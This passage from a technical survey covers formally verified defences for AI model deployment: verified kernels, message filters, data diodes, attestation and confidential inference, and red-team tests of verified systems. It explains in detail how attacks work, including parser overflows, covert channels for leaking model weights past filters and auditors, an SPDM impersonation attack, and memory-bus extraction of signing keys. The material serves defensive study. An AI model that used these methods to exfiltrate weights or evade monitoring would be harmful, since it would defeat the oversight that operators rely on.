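Daughety and colleagues pointed out that a verified base protects a system only if its engineers configure the access rights correctly. The seL4 project addresses part of this problem with a language for describing who may access what. In supported configurations, a program reads the description at boot and provably sets up the system to match. An engineer can then review one short description, but still has to notice if it grants the wrong access.

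Amazon's proof has a similar limit. If a customer stores weights in a virtual machine and leaves a file server open to the internet, outsiders can download the weights through that server even if the engine isolates the machine correctly.

### What this means for accelerators

An accelerator is a computer with its own memory, firmware and scheduling. Suppose a server runs virtual machine A, which uses an accelerator to run a model, alongside another customer's virtual machine B. Verified isolation on the host keeps B's programs out of A's ordinary memory, and a correctly configured IOMMU keeps A's accelerator out of B's ordinary memory. But the model's weights are in the accelerator's memory, and the host's Stage Two tables don't govern accesses there. If Amazon later assigns the accelerator to B, something has to erase the weights first. If A and B share the accelerator, its own hardware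 and firmware have to keep them apart.

Amazon also says that, "by design", no employee can access data that customers send to an accelerator, including on several types of machine with GPUs (quoted in AWSInsider, 2024). *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) repeats that confidentiality extends to AI accelerators by design. This may well be true, but the 330,000 lines don't establish it. The first machines to use the engine, the M9g and M9gd, are general-purpose, and managing PCI devices is among the functions still to be verified. Nitro Sandboxes, a separate isolation product, doesn't let a workload use a GPU directly, according to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026).

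The example gateway would be safer if it did not depend on isolation inside an accelerator. The designers can assign each accelerator, its host and their memory to a single domain, and treat all of it as potentially hostile. The outgoing filter can then run on a small separate computer with one core, a verified kernel and no DMA. Users' documents are harder to protect this way, because giving each user separate accelerators would be expensive. If users share an accelerator, keeping their text apart depends on software and hardware that none of these proofs cover.

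## How are guards, message parsers and one-way links verified?

A verified kernel can protect the example gateway's outgoing filter from other programs, but the filter still needs a proof of its own.

### One answer on its way out

Suppose the inference machines send answers to the filter in this format:

| Field | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Type | 1 byte | 1 for an answer |
| Request number | 4 bytes | The request that this answers |
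| Length | 2 bytes | The number of bytes of text that follow |
| Text | As stated in the length field | Plain text, at most 4,000 characters |

The filter handles each answer in five steps.

1. Receive: it copies the incoming bytes into a buffer and notes how many arrived.
2. Parse: it splits the bytes into the four fields.
3. Check: it confirms that the type is 1, the request is open, the length is at most 4,000 and every byte of text is a printable character.
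4. Rebuild: it writes a new message from the checked fields into a second, empty buffer.
5. Send: it sends the new message and closes the request.

Neither the original message nor any padding or spare bytes that came with it are forwarded, so the overlong reply that got past the gatehouse guard would not get through here.

The filter's specification can be a single theorem. Let *b* be any string of bytes, *R* any set of open requests, ‖ the joining of strings, and |*t*| the number of bytes in *t*. Then:

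- filter(*b*, *R*) = *b* if *b* = 1 ‖ *r* ‖ *L* ‖ *t*, where *r* is in *R*, *L* = |*t*| ≤ 4,000, and every byte of *t* is printable.
- filter(*b*, *R*) = nothing for every other *b*.

The first line rules out a filter that blocks everything, and the second rules out one that passes illegal messages.

Suppose a hostile program on an inference machine sends the text "Hello" but writes 4,000 in the length field. The message has 7 bytes of header and 5 of text. An unverified parser that uses the length field without checking it copies 4,000 bytes, starting at the H. The first five belong to the message, and the other 3,995 are whatever comes next in the filter's memory, perhaps an answer to another user. That answer would also be printable text, so it would pass the check and go to the attacker.

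A programmer can prevent this by comparing the length with the number of bytes that arrived, but the comparison can also be wrong. If the program stores the sum of 7 and the length in 16 bits, which can hold numbers up to 65,535, a length of 65,534 makes the sum wrap around to 5. Five bytes fit into a 12-byte message, so the parser accepts the length and reads far beyond the end.

To verify a parser, the proof tool requires proof that every read stays within the bytes received, whatever the length field contains. Code with no comparison fails this check, as does code whose comparison wraps around. The correct version compares 4,007 with 12 and rejects the message.

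### Generating the parser from a description

Few people write such proofs by hand for each format. EverParse, a parser generator, produces C code from a description of the format, and the automatic solver Z3 checks the proof obligations. *VUPER* (2026), which presents a verified parser for another family of formats, lists several similar tools, including Vest for Rust and PulseParse for the compact data format CBOR. It describes EverParse and PulseParse as non-malleable, meaning that no two different byte strings decode to the same message. This matters for a guard because a sender who could write the same length in either two bytes or four could use that choice to hide a bit in each message. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) also covers serializers, which turn fields back into bytes, as the filter's rebuild step does.

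A parser generator can enforce part of the security policy as well as the format. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) starts from flaws in commercial security gateways. In one Palo Alto Networks product, two layers of software parsed the same web address differently, which let attackers bypass the login. A Cisco flaw from 2025 bypassed the patch for a flaw found in the same component seven years earlier. Both products failed because their code parsed requests incorrectly, not because the policy was wrong.

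Their remedy is to put the request, the user's role and permissions, and eight policy rules into one 75-byte buffer. The parser accepts the buffer only if the request matches one of the rules. Suppose one rule lets administrators read and change a setting, and another lets operators read it. An operator's request to change the setting matches neither rule, so the parser rejects it as it would a malformed message. Unused rule slots hold a reserved value that no request can match, so an empty policy blocks every request.

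Iammongkol and colleagues prove that the parser accepts a buffer if and only if the policy's decision function accepts the request. The proof covers every policy, request and user session, so changing the rules needs no new proof. A 245-line description produces about 4,000 lines of verified C. The policy language is restricted because the parser only reads forward and can't handle wildcards in addresses. The proof assumes that EverParse, Z3, the C compiler and the code that copies bytes into the buffer are correct. In their demonstration, seL4 ensures that every request goes through the parser.

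The gateway's filter could use the same trick by copying up to eight open request numbers in front of each answer. The parser would then accept the answer only if its number matched one of them.

### Rules for more complicated messages

Many guards do more than accept or reject messages. *Guardol* (Gacek, Hardin and colleagues) lists other typical operations, such as changing, adding or dropping fields and writing audit messages. Rockwell Collins, a US avionics and defense company, developed Guardol as a programming language for guards. Users write a guard's program and the properties it should have in the same language. According to *Introduction to the Guardol Language and Verification System* (Hardin, Slind and colleagues, 2011), the system generates code in Ada, a language common in defense software, and translates the properties for an automatic solver.

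That solver handles tree-shaped data, such as an email that contains another email with its own attachments. A guard has to inspect such a message at every level, and no fixed number of checks covers every depth of nesting. The proof therefore uses induction. It shows that the guard correctly handles a part with nothing inside it, and that it correctly handles a message if it correctly handles all of the message's parts.

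*High-Performance Regular Expression Processing for Cross-Domain Systems with High Assurance Requirements* (Hardin and Slind, 2014) describes a simpler kind of rule. A customer wanted a guard to admit log messages only if they matched a regular expression, which is a text pattern. For example, the pattern [a–t]\* matches any string of letters from a to t, so it matches "combat" but not "wombat".

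After each character, their matcher works out what pattern the rest of the text must match. If the pattern is [a–t]\*, the rest of "combat" must still match [a–t]\* after the c, but nothing can match after the w of "wombat". They used a proof checker to prove that the matcher accepts exactly the strings that the pattern describes.

This matcher was too slow for a guard, so the generated code used a table that lists the next state for each current state and character. In 2014 a machine-checked proof that the table always agrees with the matcher was still future work, as was a proof connecting Guardol programs to machine code. Hardin's *Achieving High Speed and High Assurance in a Hardware-Based Cross-Domain System* describes what seems to be the next step, a toolchain that generates a verified table for guards built on FPGAs (reprogrammable chips).

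Hardin and Slind also specify a filter that replaces the forbidden word "monkey" with dashes. The specification requires that, for every input, the output doesn't contain "monkey". A filter that deleted the word instead would turn "monmonkeykey" into "monkey", and trying to prove that it met the specification would expose the mistake. A correct filter still passes "m0nkey", because the specification forbids only "monkey".

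Filters can also be part of a larger generated system. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded tools for this in its CASE program, which let engineers generate message filters from formal descriptions of legal messages. Hatcliff (2025) shows a demonstration with Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, based on Air Force drone software. Engineers put older, less trusted code into a virtual machine and placed filters and monitors around it. The HAMR tool then generated the seL4 configuration from a model of the whole system, so that data could flow only along the connections in the model. This addresses the configuration problem that Daughety and colleagues raised for cross-domain systems, if the model is right and HAMR translates it correctly.

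### A guard on a verified processor

Rockwell Collins built its Turnstile guard on the AAMP7G, a processor that keeps programs in separate partitions. The separation kernel is in the microcode, the processor's lowest level of instructions.

*Using Formal Methods in a Security Certification* (Wilding, 2006) reports that the proof covered a design model that matched the processor's microcode line for line. The ACL2 theorem prover checked hundreds of pages of definitions and intermediate results. Rockwell Collins' *Turnstile* (2007) adds that people compared the model with the microcode in an intensive review. This comparison was the weakest step in the argument because no machine checked it. In May 2005, the US National Security Agency certified the processor to handle everything from unclassified to the most secret information at once.

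The patent *Evaluatable high-assurance guard for security applications* (Hardin, Greve and colleagues, 2009) describes a design that puts input, the guard and output in separate partitions. If the only route from input to output leads through the guard, evaluators can concentrate on the guard's code. Greve, Wilding and Vanfleet had already used a formal definition of separation in a proof about a firewall program in *A Separation Kernel Formal Security Policy* (2003).

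Turnstile follows this plan. The guard function has its own partition, so analysts can examine it separately from startup, auditing and health monitoring. According to the abstract of *Turnstile*, separate computers running a hardened version of Linux handle the network traffic. These computers are far too complex for the same kind of proof, and the design does not rely on them to decide what may pass. Hardin and Slind reported that Turnstile was accredited at the highest level of the US intelligence rules of the time, and that several applications were using it.

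Such foundations seem to have been unusual. In *A High-assurance, Virtual Guard Architecture* (2012), Heckman, Schell and Reed complained that most guards ran on low-assurance systems that an attacker could subvert. They were promoting their own company's alternative, but Daughety and colleagues made much the same complaint in 2021.

### The Air Force design and its claim to be first

Daughety and colleagues designed vCDS for cloud servers. Their prototype ran High and Low as two Linux virtual machines on seL4, with a guard between them. The link from Low to High is a software diode, a region of memory that Low can write to and High can only read. From High to Low, the guard checks a cryptographic hash to make sure nobody has altered the data, and filters packets by address and port. The prototype moved about 327 megabytes per second from Low to High, 19% less than an ordinary Linux program.

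The claim that vCDS is the first cross-domain solution with a formally verified trusted computing base is wrong in this broad form, or at least depends on a narrow reading of "verified". Turnstile ran on a processor with a machine-checked separation proof more than a decade before vCDS. Potts and colleagues also wrote in 2014 that developers were already building cross-domain solutions on seL4.

Daughety and colleagues may well have published the first general-purpose design on a kernel whose proofs cover the complete behavior of its code. This narrower claim is easier to defend because seL4 has such proofs, whereas the AAMP7G proof concerns separation in a model of the microcode. But the trusted computing base contains more than the kernel, and Daughety and colleagues acknowledge that much of the rest has no proof. The unproved parts include the AMD processor's memory encryption, which is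 supposed to protect High on a remote server, and the program that computes the guard's hash. Since seL4's proofs don't cover virtual machines even on Intel's similar processors, they probably didn't cover the kernel configuration in this prototype either.

Daughety and colleagues' auditing tool has a similar gap, and they say it still needs its own proof. Its central algorithm, as printed, lists only connections already in the system's description, and the tool then compares that list with the same description. It's hard to see how this would catch a connection that an engineer granted by mistake.

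### What a data diode guarantees

An optical diode has a light source at the sending end of a fiber and only a light detector at the receiving end, so data cannot travel back through the fiber. Software cannot change this, and the guarantee holds even if an attacker controls both computers. It covers only that fiber, though, and a forgotten management cable between the two sides would bypass it.

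*Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) distinguishes this kind of link from one that is one-way only by policy, such as an ordinary network connection with outgoing traffic disabled. A policy-based link depends on correct software and settings, and the diode in vCDS is closer to this type. It may be quite reliable on a correctly configured verified kernel, but it still depends on the kernel, the settings and the processor all working.

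A one-way link also doesn't make incoming data harmless. Srinivasan and Vasu, who have filed for a patent on their design, propose an AI terminal that receives data by broadcast and has no network connection. They list ways a malicious broadcast could still compromise it, including overflows in the packet decoder, bugs in the parser and files that expand until they fill the memory. They would defend against these attacks by checking a digital signature before any other processing.

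They also present a theorem that a remote attacker cannot reach any part of the terminal. This follows almost entirely from their definitions, because they count the broadcast receiver as reachable only by someone with a transmitter nearby. An attacker who took over the real broadcaster and its signing key could reach every terminal from anywhere in the world, but they classify this as a supply chain threat.

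Signatures would help the example gateway even less, because its requests come from unvetted users. The front-end machine could sign each request, but it would sign malicious ones too. The parser on the receiving side therefore has to be safe for every possible input, which makes it a good candidate for EverParse.

### Reliable delivery without acknowledgements

Because the sender never learns what arrived, the software at both ends of a diode has to make losses rare and easy to repair.

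As with the repaired queue, limiting the sending speed prevents most losses. The sender also numbers the packets and adds a checksum to each, so the receiver can tell which are missing or damaged. The sender transmits extra data in advance to repair the remaining losses.

If a file consists of a billion packets and one in a million is lost at random, about 1,000 will be missing. Sending everything twice doubles the traffic, but both copies of a packet are lost only once in 10^12 cases, so the expected number of missing packets falls to 0.001.

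A parity packet is cheaper. After every ten packets, the sender adds an eleventh:

*P* = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *p*₁₀

If *p*₄ gets lost, the receiver combines *P* with the other nine packets in the same way, and everything except *p*₄ cancels out. The repair fails only if at least two of the eleven packets are missing. There are 55 possible pairs, so the chance of failure is about 55 × 10^-12 per group. With 100 million groups, about one file in 180 will be incomplete. The extra packet in each group adds 10% to the traffic. Real losses often come in bursts, so the sender should spread each group out over time. Practical systems can use stronger codes that repair several losses per group.

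No error-correcting code eliminates the chance of loss. The receiver must detect and reject an incomplete file, then alert its operators, who can request it again by another route. On the gateway's exit link, parity packets should be computed after the filter. If the inference machines supplied these packets, a hostile program could fill them with stolen data.

### Hidden data in headers and timing

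The addresses, numbers and options in a packet's header can also carry hidden data, as can the time the packet is sent. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway device that removes most of the freedom to vary the header and timing.

The device would help an outside auditor check, for example under an international agreement, that a data center isn't running undeclared work. It records a hash, a short fingerprint, of everything that enters or leaves. The auditor can later demand the original data and check it against the hash. This works only if the operator can't smuggle results out in places that the hashes don't cover.

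Headers can carry hidden data. Each new TCP connection starts with a 32-bit sequence number that the sender chooses, so eight connections could carry a 256-bit key. The device overwrites such fields, but it can't use a fixed value, because predictable sequence numbers let attackers hijack connections. It needs random values that neither the operator nor the auditor controls.

The two parties therefore flip a coin electronically. Each picks a random number and publishes a commitment, which hides the number but prevents the party from changing it after seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them with ⊕. The result is random if at least one party chose honestly. Passive splitters in the fiber give both sides a copy of the light, so each can check that the device used the agreed values.

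To close timing channels, the device collects packets and releases them on a fixed schedule, but the operator could still signal through the number and order of packets. On a link of 100 gigabits per second, a 10-millisecond window has room for up to 625,000 small packets. By choosing how many to send, the operator could signal about 19 bits per window, or 1,900 bits per second. The order of packets from different connections could carry much more, since even ten packets can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, enough to encode almost 22 bits. Cankaya and colleagues therefore fix both the number of packets per connection in each window and the order of the connections. The operator can then signal only by opening and closing connections.

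Fake failures are harder to prevent. A data center with 200,000 processors might have 96 genuine hardware failures a day. If the operator fakes failures at that rate, and each one cuts off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), they can encode about 13 bits in where each answer stops. That is roughly 1,000 bits a day, enough for a few encryption keys.

Nobody has yet tested the complete device, and Cankaya and colleagues offer no formal proof. Formal proof would suit some of its tasks, such as showing that every overwritten field contains the next agreed random value. The example gateway can use a simpler method because its exit link is one-way and needs no ordinary internet connections. Its filter can write nearly the same header on every packet, with a counter that increases by one each time.

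### What a correct filter still lets through

Even after all these measures, Cankaya and colleagues expect the model's answers to carry far more hidden data than any other channel. They assume an auditor reruns the model on the same request and compares the results. Rounding differences between runs still let a dishonest operator hide about 0.1 bits per token, close to the one bit in ten words assumed for the gateway. With 200,000 processors each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. They think exactly repeatable computation could reduce this rate toward zero.

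The filter's theorem doesn't help with this, because it concerns only whether a message is legal. It does limit how much each message can carry. If a rule allows *N* different messages, a hostile program can convey at most log₂ *N* bits by choosing among them. At the gatehouse, where the request fixes the number, the choice between ADMIT and REFUSE conveys at most one bit. The gateway's rule allows up to 4,000 characters, with 95 printable possibilities for each, so an answer can carry about 26,000 bits. A hostile program could write a 256-bit key openly in 39 characters.

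A narrower rule lowers this limit. If users only need the model to sort documents into eight categories, the filter can allow just those eight words. If the filter also fixes the order and timing of the answers, each answer carries at most three bits, so sending a key takes at least 86 answers. But a model restricted this way can't do most of what people want from it.

For ordinary text, the designers have to rely on the bandwidth cap, which is easy to specify and prove. The filter keeps a count of the bits it has sent, and the theorem is that this count never grows by more than a million in any second, whatever the inference machines do. The proof doesn't show that a million is the right number. Iammongkol and colleagues likewise say their own work establishes that the code enforces a policy faithfully, not that the policy is secure.

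## Can processors and accelerators prove what they are running?

The filter's proof applies to one particular program, so it protects the gateway only while that program is running. The key server has a similar problem. Its handshake can confirm that it is connected to the inference machine, but an intruder who has replaced the machine's software could use the machine's keys to pass the same check. Attestation addresses this by having the machine send signed evidence of its identity and the software it runs. The key server releases the key to the weights only if it recognizes both.

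Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that shields a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and hypervisor. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP shield whole virtual machines, and Intel's older SGX shields single programs. NVIDIA offers a comparable mode on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

### From encrypted weights to a running model

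Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design for running a model on a cloud provider's machines without letting the provider read the weights. The encrypted weights can be kept in ordinary storage. A shielded program, called the enclave, fetches them and must then obtain the key to decrypt them. The sequence is as follows, with a nonce added as in NVIDIA's version.

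1. Measure: while the machine starts, each program computes a hash of the next one before running it. The hardware keeps a running value *M* and replaces it each time with H(*M* ‖ H(next program)), where H is the hash function.
2. Sign: the enclave creates a temporary key pair and keeps the private half. The hardware signs a document that contains *M*, the temporary public key and a nonce from the verifier.
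3. Verify: the verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the hardware maker's certificate, and compares *M* with the value it expects.
4. Release: the key service encrypts the weight key with the temporary public key and sends it to the enclave.
5. Load: the enclave decrypts the weight key, then the weights.

If an intruder changes one line of the inference program, its hash changes, and so does *M*. The altered program can't hide the change, because an earlier program recorded the hash before the altered one started. It also can't restore *M* afterwards, since that would require finding an input that brings the hash function back to the expected value. Resending a recorded document from an unaltered machine fails because the nonce is out of date. Forwarding a fresh document doesn't help either, because only the unaltered machine's enclave can decrypt the reply.

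The goal is a form of agreement, as in the TLS proofs. Whenever the key service releases the weight key to a public key, a genuine device running the approved software must have created that public key for this request.

*M* identifies a program but doesn't show that it is trustworthy, since even an enclave that copies the weights to an open server has a valid hash. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to read the enclave's source code and independently build an identical binary from it. Otherwise the party that builds the enclave could add a back door that the others wouldn't see. Old versions are also a risk, because an attacker can start one that has a known flaw and exploit it to get the key if the key service still accepts that version's hash.

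The key service's settings matter just as much. In the most convenient arrangement, the cloud provider runs the key service, which releases keys under a policy that the model owner writes. An attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can edit the policy and download the weights without compromising an enclave. Running the key service on the owner's machine avoids this, but the owner then has to build it securely and implement the verification correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's two highest levels as effectively requiring the key service to be inside the trusted execution environment, so that the key never leaves it.

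### A small loader and a customer's data center

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes how the company is adapting this design to accelerators that don't fully support confidential computing. Most of the inference software stays untrusted and can change often. A small loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts data, passes it to the accelerator and encrypts the results. The loader looks like an accelerator to the rest of the system. It runs only programs signed by a build server, which confirms that several engineers have reviewed them.

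This keeps the trusted part small, as in Rushby's designs, but the loader depends on the hypervisor for its isolation. Anthropic also wants hardware-encrypted memory, but considers the features for sharing such memory with an accelerator too immature, and for now relies on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. A verified hypervisor would therefore help more than a better attestation protocol. Anthropic called the work an early sketch and suggested that the loader might later also limit outgoing bandwidth or require a safety classifier's signature before running the model.

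NVIDIA's reference architecture is for a model company whose customer wants to run the model in the customer's own data center. The customer's documents stay on site, and the model's weights stay secret from the customer. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes evidence about the processor, the GPU, the virtual machine, the workload and the policy the workload runs under. The verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware, disabled security features and revoked certificates.

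Attesting only the GPU would leave a large gap. Intel points out that the GPU's protected environment relies on the processor's to establish trust in the GPU and to manage the data that flows between them. According to NVIDIA, a GPU that passes attestation also doesn't become available until the user or the management software explicitly sets it to "Ready". A careless script could presumably do this without checking the attestation result.

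### How an accelerator identifies itself

A host needs to know that an accelerator is genuine and runs the right firmware before sending it model weights. Somebody may have swapped the card during shipping or placed a recording device in the slot. SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, is the standard handshake for checking this. DMTF, an industry group whose members include AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, maintains it.

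In a typical exchange, the host and the device first agree on a version and a set of algorithms. The device sends a certificate for its public key and signs the host's nonce to show that it has the private key. It can also sign measurements of its firmware. The two sides then set up an encrypted session, either by generating a fresh shared secret and proving their identities with certificates and signatures, or by proving that they know a pre-shared key.

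*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how NVIDIA uses SPDM. The driver in the protected virtual machine opens a session with the GPU's firmware and agrees on a key with it. The GPU runs no programs until attestation succeeds. The GPU can read only the pages of the virtual machine's memory marked as shared, so the driver puts encrypted data there and the GPU decrypts it after copying it into its own protected memory. This lets an accelerator use direct memory access without exposing everything on the host. The system clears the GPU's state before shutting down the virtual machine.

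Hopper GPUs send data unencrypted over NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs in a server, while Blackwell GPUs encrypt it. The GPUs also stop the baseboard management controller from reaching customers' data, which closes part of the forgotten route around the example gateway.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that immutability and formal verification provide the foundation for a root of trust, the component where the chain of checks begins. They don't specify what has been proved about NVIDIA's root of trust.

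### Two handshakes that were unsafe together

In *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (2023), Cremers, Dax and Naska built the first formal models of the protocol's three modes: device attestation, sessions with certificates and sessions with pre-shared keys. They modeled version 1.2.1 of the standard in Tamarin, the prover used for the TLS 1.3 and WPA2 analyses. SPDM borrows ideas from TLS 1.3, but its rules for message order are more complicated, and so is the record of earlier messages that each signature covers.

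Their later paper, *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, modeled the modes together, including switches between them. Tamarin found an attack that let someone on the network impersonate the holder of a pre-shared key without knowing the key.

Suppose a device accepts sessions based on either certificates or pre-shared keys, and requires the host to prove its identity. The attacker starts a certificate session. Anyone can do this, because the two sides generate their shared secret before the host has identified itself. The device should then wait for the host's signature, but the attacker instead sends the closing message of the pre-shared-key handshake. That message contains no signature, only a checksum made with a key from the current session. In a normal pre-shared-key session, computing this checksum requires the pre-shared key. Here the session's secret came from an exchange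 with the attacker, so the attacker can compute the checksum. The device accepts it and treats the attacker as the authorized host.

Each handshake can be secure by itself and still permit this attack, which uses the first half of one and the second half of the other. The flaw in draft 10 of TLS 1.3 also depended on several kinds of handshake interacting. When a vendor says it has proved "the protocol" secure, an evaluator should therefore ask whether the model includes every mode enabled in the product.

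The researchers successfully carried out the attack against libspdm, the reference implementation, and DMTF rated the flaw's severity 9 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-31127* (2023) lists version 1.0 and versions 2.0 to 2.3 as affected. Only devices were vulnerable, not hosts, and only if they supported both kinds of session and required mutual authentication. Devices that used the simpler variant of the pre-shared-key handshake, which has no closing message, were safe. The vulnerable devices didn't keep track of which handshake they were in, and NIST's *CVE-2023-31127* (2023) files the flaw under improper authentication and "Incomplete Internal State Distinction".

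OpenCVE's entry adds that the SPDM specification doesn't contain the vulnerability. The researchers disagree, and found the attack in a model of the standard rather than in the code. Their account is more convincing, because DMTF later changed the standard as well as the reference implementation.

The repair requires a device to finish a session with the handshake that started it. The researchers added the repair to the complete model and proved that the repaired protocol achieves its main security goals and that no attack can combine the modes. As with WPA2, the proof needed many supporting lemmas. The proof doesn't show that any particular chip's firmware includes the repair.

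### True evidence about the wrong machine

A user who wants to send a confidential document to the model needs attestation as well as an encrypted connection. TLS can show that the other end holds the key for a certain web address, but not what software that machine is running. Attestation identifies the software, and developers combine it with TLS because attestation alone doesn't establish who is at the other end of the connection. The combination is called attested TLS.

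The simplest way to combine attestation with TLS is to open a TLS connection and send the evidence through it. Suppose an attacker has taken over a server at the right address. The user's program connects and sends a nonce. The attacker passes the nonce to a genuine enclave elsewhere, receives valid evidence with the right measurement and forwards it to the user. The user's checks of the signature, nonce and software all pass, but the user is connected to the attacker. This is Lowe's attack in a new setting, since the evidence is genuine but belongs to a different session.

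The missing piece is a link between the evidence and the connection. The hardware can sign a few bytes of the enclave's choosing along with *M*, so the enclave can include

H(nonce ‖ TLS public key ‖ value derived from this session's secret)

The nonce shows that the evidence is new. The public key shows that the enclave attests to the key at the other end of the connection, so attackers can no longer pass off somebody else's evidence as their own. The third value ties the evidence to this one connection, which helps if the TLS private key has leaked or if several machines share it. Omitting each value can allow a different attack.

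Intel's RA-TLS puts the evidence into the server's certificate. Because the server can create the certificate before anyone connects, the evidence includes the public key but no nonce from the client. Muhammad Usama Sardar and his co-authors modeled the protocol in ProVerif in 2024 and found that an attacker could replay old evidence, which could make a machine look sound after it no longer was.

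Some later designs have fixed part of this. NVIDIA's architecture uses a nonce from the verifier, and its open-source key service, which NVIDIA identifies as Trustee, uses a protocol in which the signature covers both the nonce and the workload's public key. This protects the release of the weight key, because only the attested workload can decrypt the reply, but it doesn't automatically protect a user's connection to the finished service. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the TLS standard, set up a working group in 2025 to define a common way to carry attestation evidence in TLS. Until products adopt one, a buyer has to ask each supplier which values the hardware signs.

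Formal analysis has found similar gaps beneath TLS. A model of SEV-SNP's software interface confirmed most of its critical properties, but showed that messages between a virtual machine and AMD's security processor aren't tied to one particular chip. In the model, an attacker could use this to compromise part of the attestation report. Sardar (2024) reported a formal proof that Intel's claimed trusted computing base for TDX attestation was insecure, and the first formal analysis of attestation for Arm's confidential computing architecture.

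### What keeps the signing key secret?

All of these proofs assume that the attacker doesn't have the hardware's signing key. Researchers can model an attacker who steals keys and work out what stays secure, as Cremers, Horvat and colleagues did for TLS. But protocol analysis can't determine whether a real chip leaks its key, because that depends on the chip's wiring, its firmware and who can access it.

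An attacker who has the key can sign any *M*, and so can make an ordinary, unprotected computer pass verification as an enclave running the approved software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore require the service provider to guarantee that this key stays secret.

### Three attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments that exploit the connection between a server's processor and its memory modules. Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. WireTap came from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, who also developed TEE.fail with a third partner. All three attacks require the attacker to open the server, install a device, and control the server's ordinary software.

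| Attack | What it required | What it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | A device costing about $50, on a server with DDR4 memory | Protected memory on Intel SGX and attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Equipment costing less than $1,000, on a server with DDR4 memory | The signing key of Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | Equipment costing less than $1,000, on a server with the newer DDR5 memory | Signing keys and other secrets on Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP |

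These attacks work without breaking the cipher, because server processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always looks the same. Someone who records the memory traffic can see when a value repeats, and enough repetitions during a signing operation can reveal the key. In Battering RAM, an active attack, the device behaves normally while the server starts and later redirects the processor to the wrong memory. Encrypting each write with a fresh number, and checking that nobody has restored old contents, would prevent much of this. The first SGX processors protected a small area of memory this way, but extending the protection to a whole server's memory takes up space and reduces speed.

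In NVIDIA's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur call it "unacceptable" for repeated messages to look identical on the link between processor and GPU, and they describe a counter that ensures each message is encrypted differently. For the host's memory, they rely on whatever protection the processor's maker provides.

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind lie outside their threat models. That fairly describes what they promised, but it is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's goals. In NVIDIA's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur put "basic physical attacks" in scope and "sophisticated" ones out of scope, and their example of a basic attack is a device inserted into the connection to a GPU or to DDR memory. TEE.fail, which appeared two months after that edition, used forged processor evidence to undermine GPU attestation as well, so a workload could appear protected when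 it wasn't. NVIDIA can't meet its goal unless Intel and AMD also meet it.

Many people have physical access to a data center's servers, including technicians, contractors and whoever delivers the hardware. Under NVIDIA's reference architecture, the customer owns the building, and the model company wants to hide its weights from that customer. A customer prepared to open one of its own servers could defeat the main protection for less than the price of a laptop. A contract and the threat of a lawsuit may deter an ordinary company, but they would do little to deter a state.

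A stolen signing key works anywhere, so guarding the building isn't enough either. An attacker can buy a server with the same kind of processor, extract its key and use it to sign evidence for a machine outside the data center. If the key service accepts any genuine processor that reports the right software, it will send this machine the weight key. The service should therefore accept evidence only from individually listed processors that the operator has installed and kept under guard since delivery.

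The example gateway can do this more easily than a public cloud because one operator owns the weights, the machines and the building. Attestation would catch altered software and swapped cards, while guards, locked racks and the rule that two people carry the drives would have to prevent tampering with the memory. This still falls short of RAND's 2024 recommendations for its two highest security levels, which call for trusted execution environments that themselves resist physical attack.

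## What happened when verified systems were attacked and tested?

Proofs about protocols, kernels and filters assume that the hardware works correctly, so the memory-bus attacks of 2025 don't contradict any of them. Testers have also attacked verified software directly. The best-known case is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a DARPA program that rebuilt the software of drones, a helicopter and cars, then had professionals try to hack them.

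### DARPA's quadcopter and helicopter

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the program's assumed attackers, who know everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but can't touch it. A red team, professional testers who play the attacker, first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious flaws in all of them. The testers connected to a commercial quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

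The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter with a slightly more powerful processor and a small new operating system called eChronos. They rewrote much of the flight control and radio software in Ivory, a restricted language that produces memory-safe C code, which can't read or write outside the memory meant for it. The result had about 80,000 lines of what the program called high-assurance code, and the team proved three things about it.

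- The software is memory-safe, which rules out buffer overflows and similar attacks.
- The quadcopter drops every message that is malformed or doesn't come from an authenticated sender.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually affects the motors.

The red team got another six weeks with the source code and all the design documents, but failed to disrupt the quadcopter by radio. A testing expert at DARPA said the rebuilt machine was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

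seL4 played no part in that result, because the quadcopter was running eChronos. According to the project timeline in Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, engineers had seL4 running on the helicopter, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, in March 2014. The quadcopter got a second computer with seL4 in August 2015, along with an untrusted Linux virtual machine for the red team to attack.

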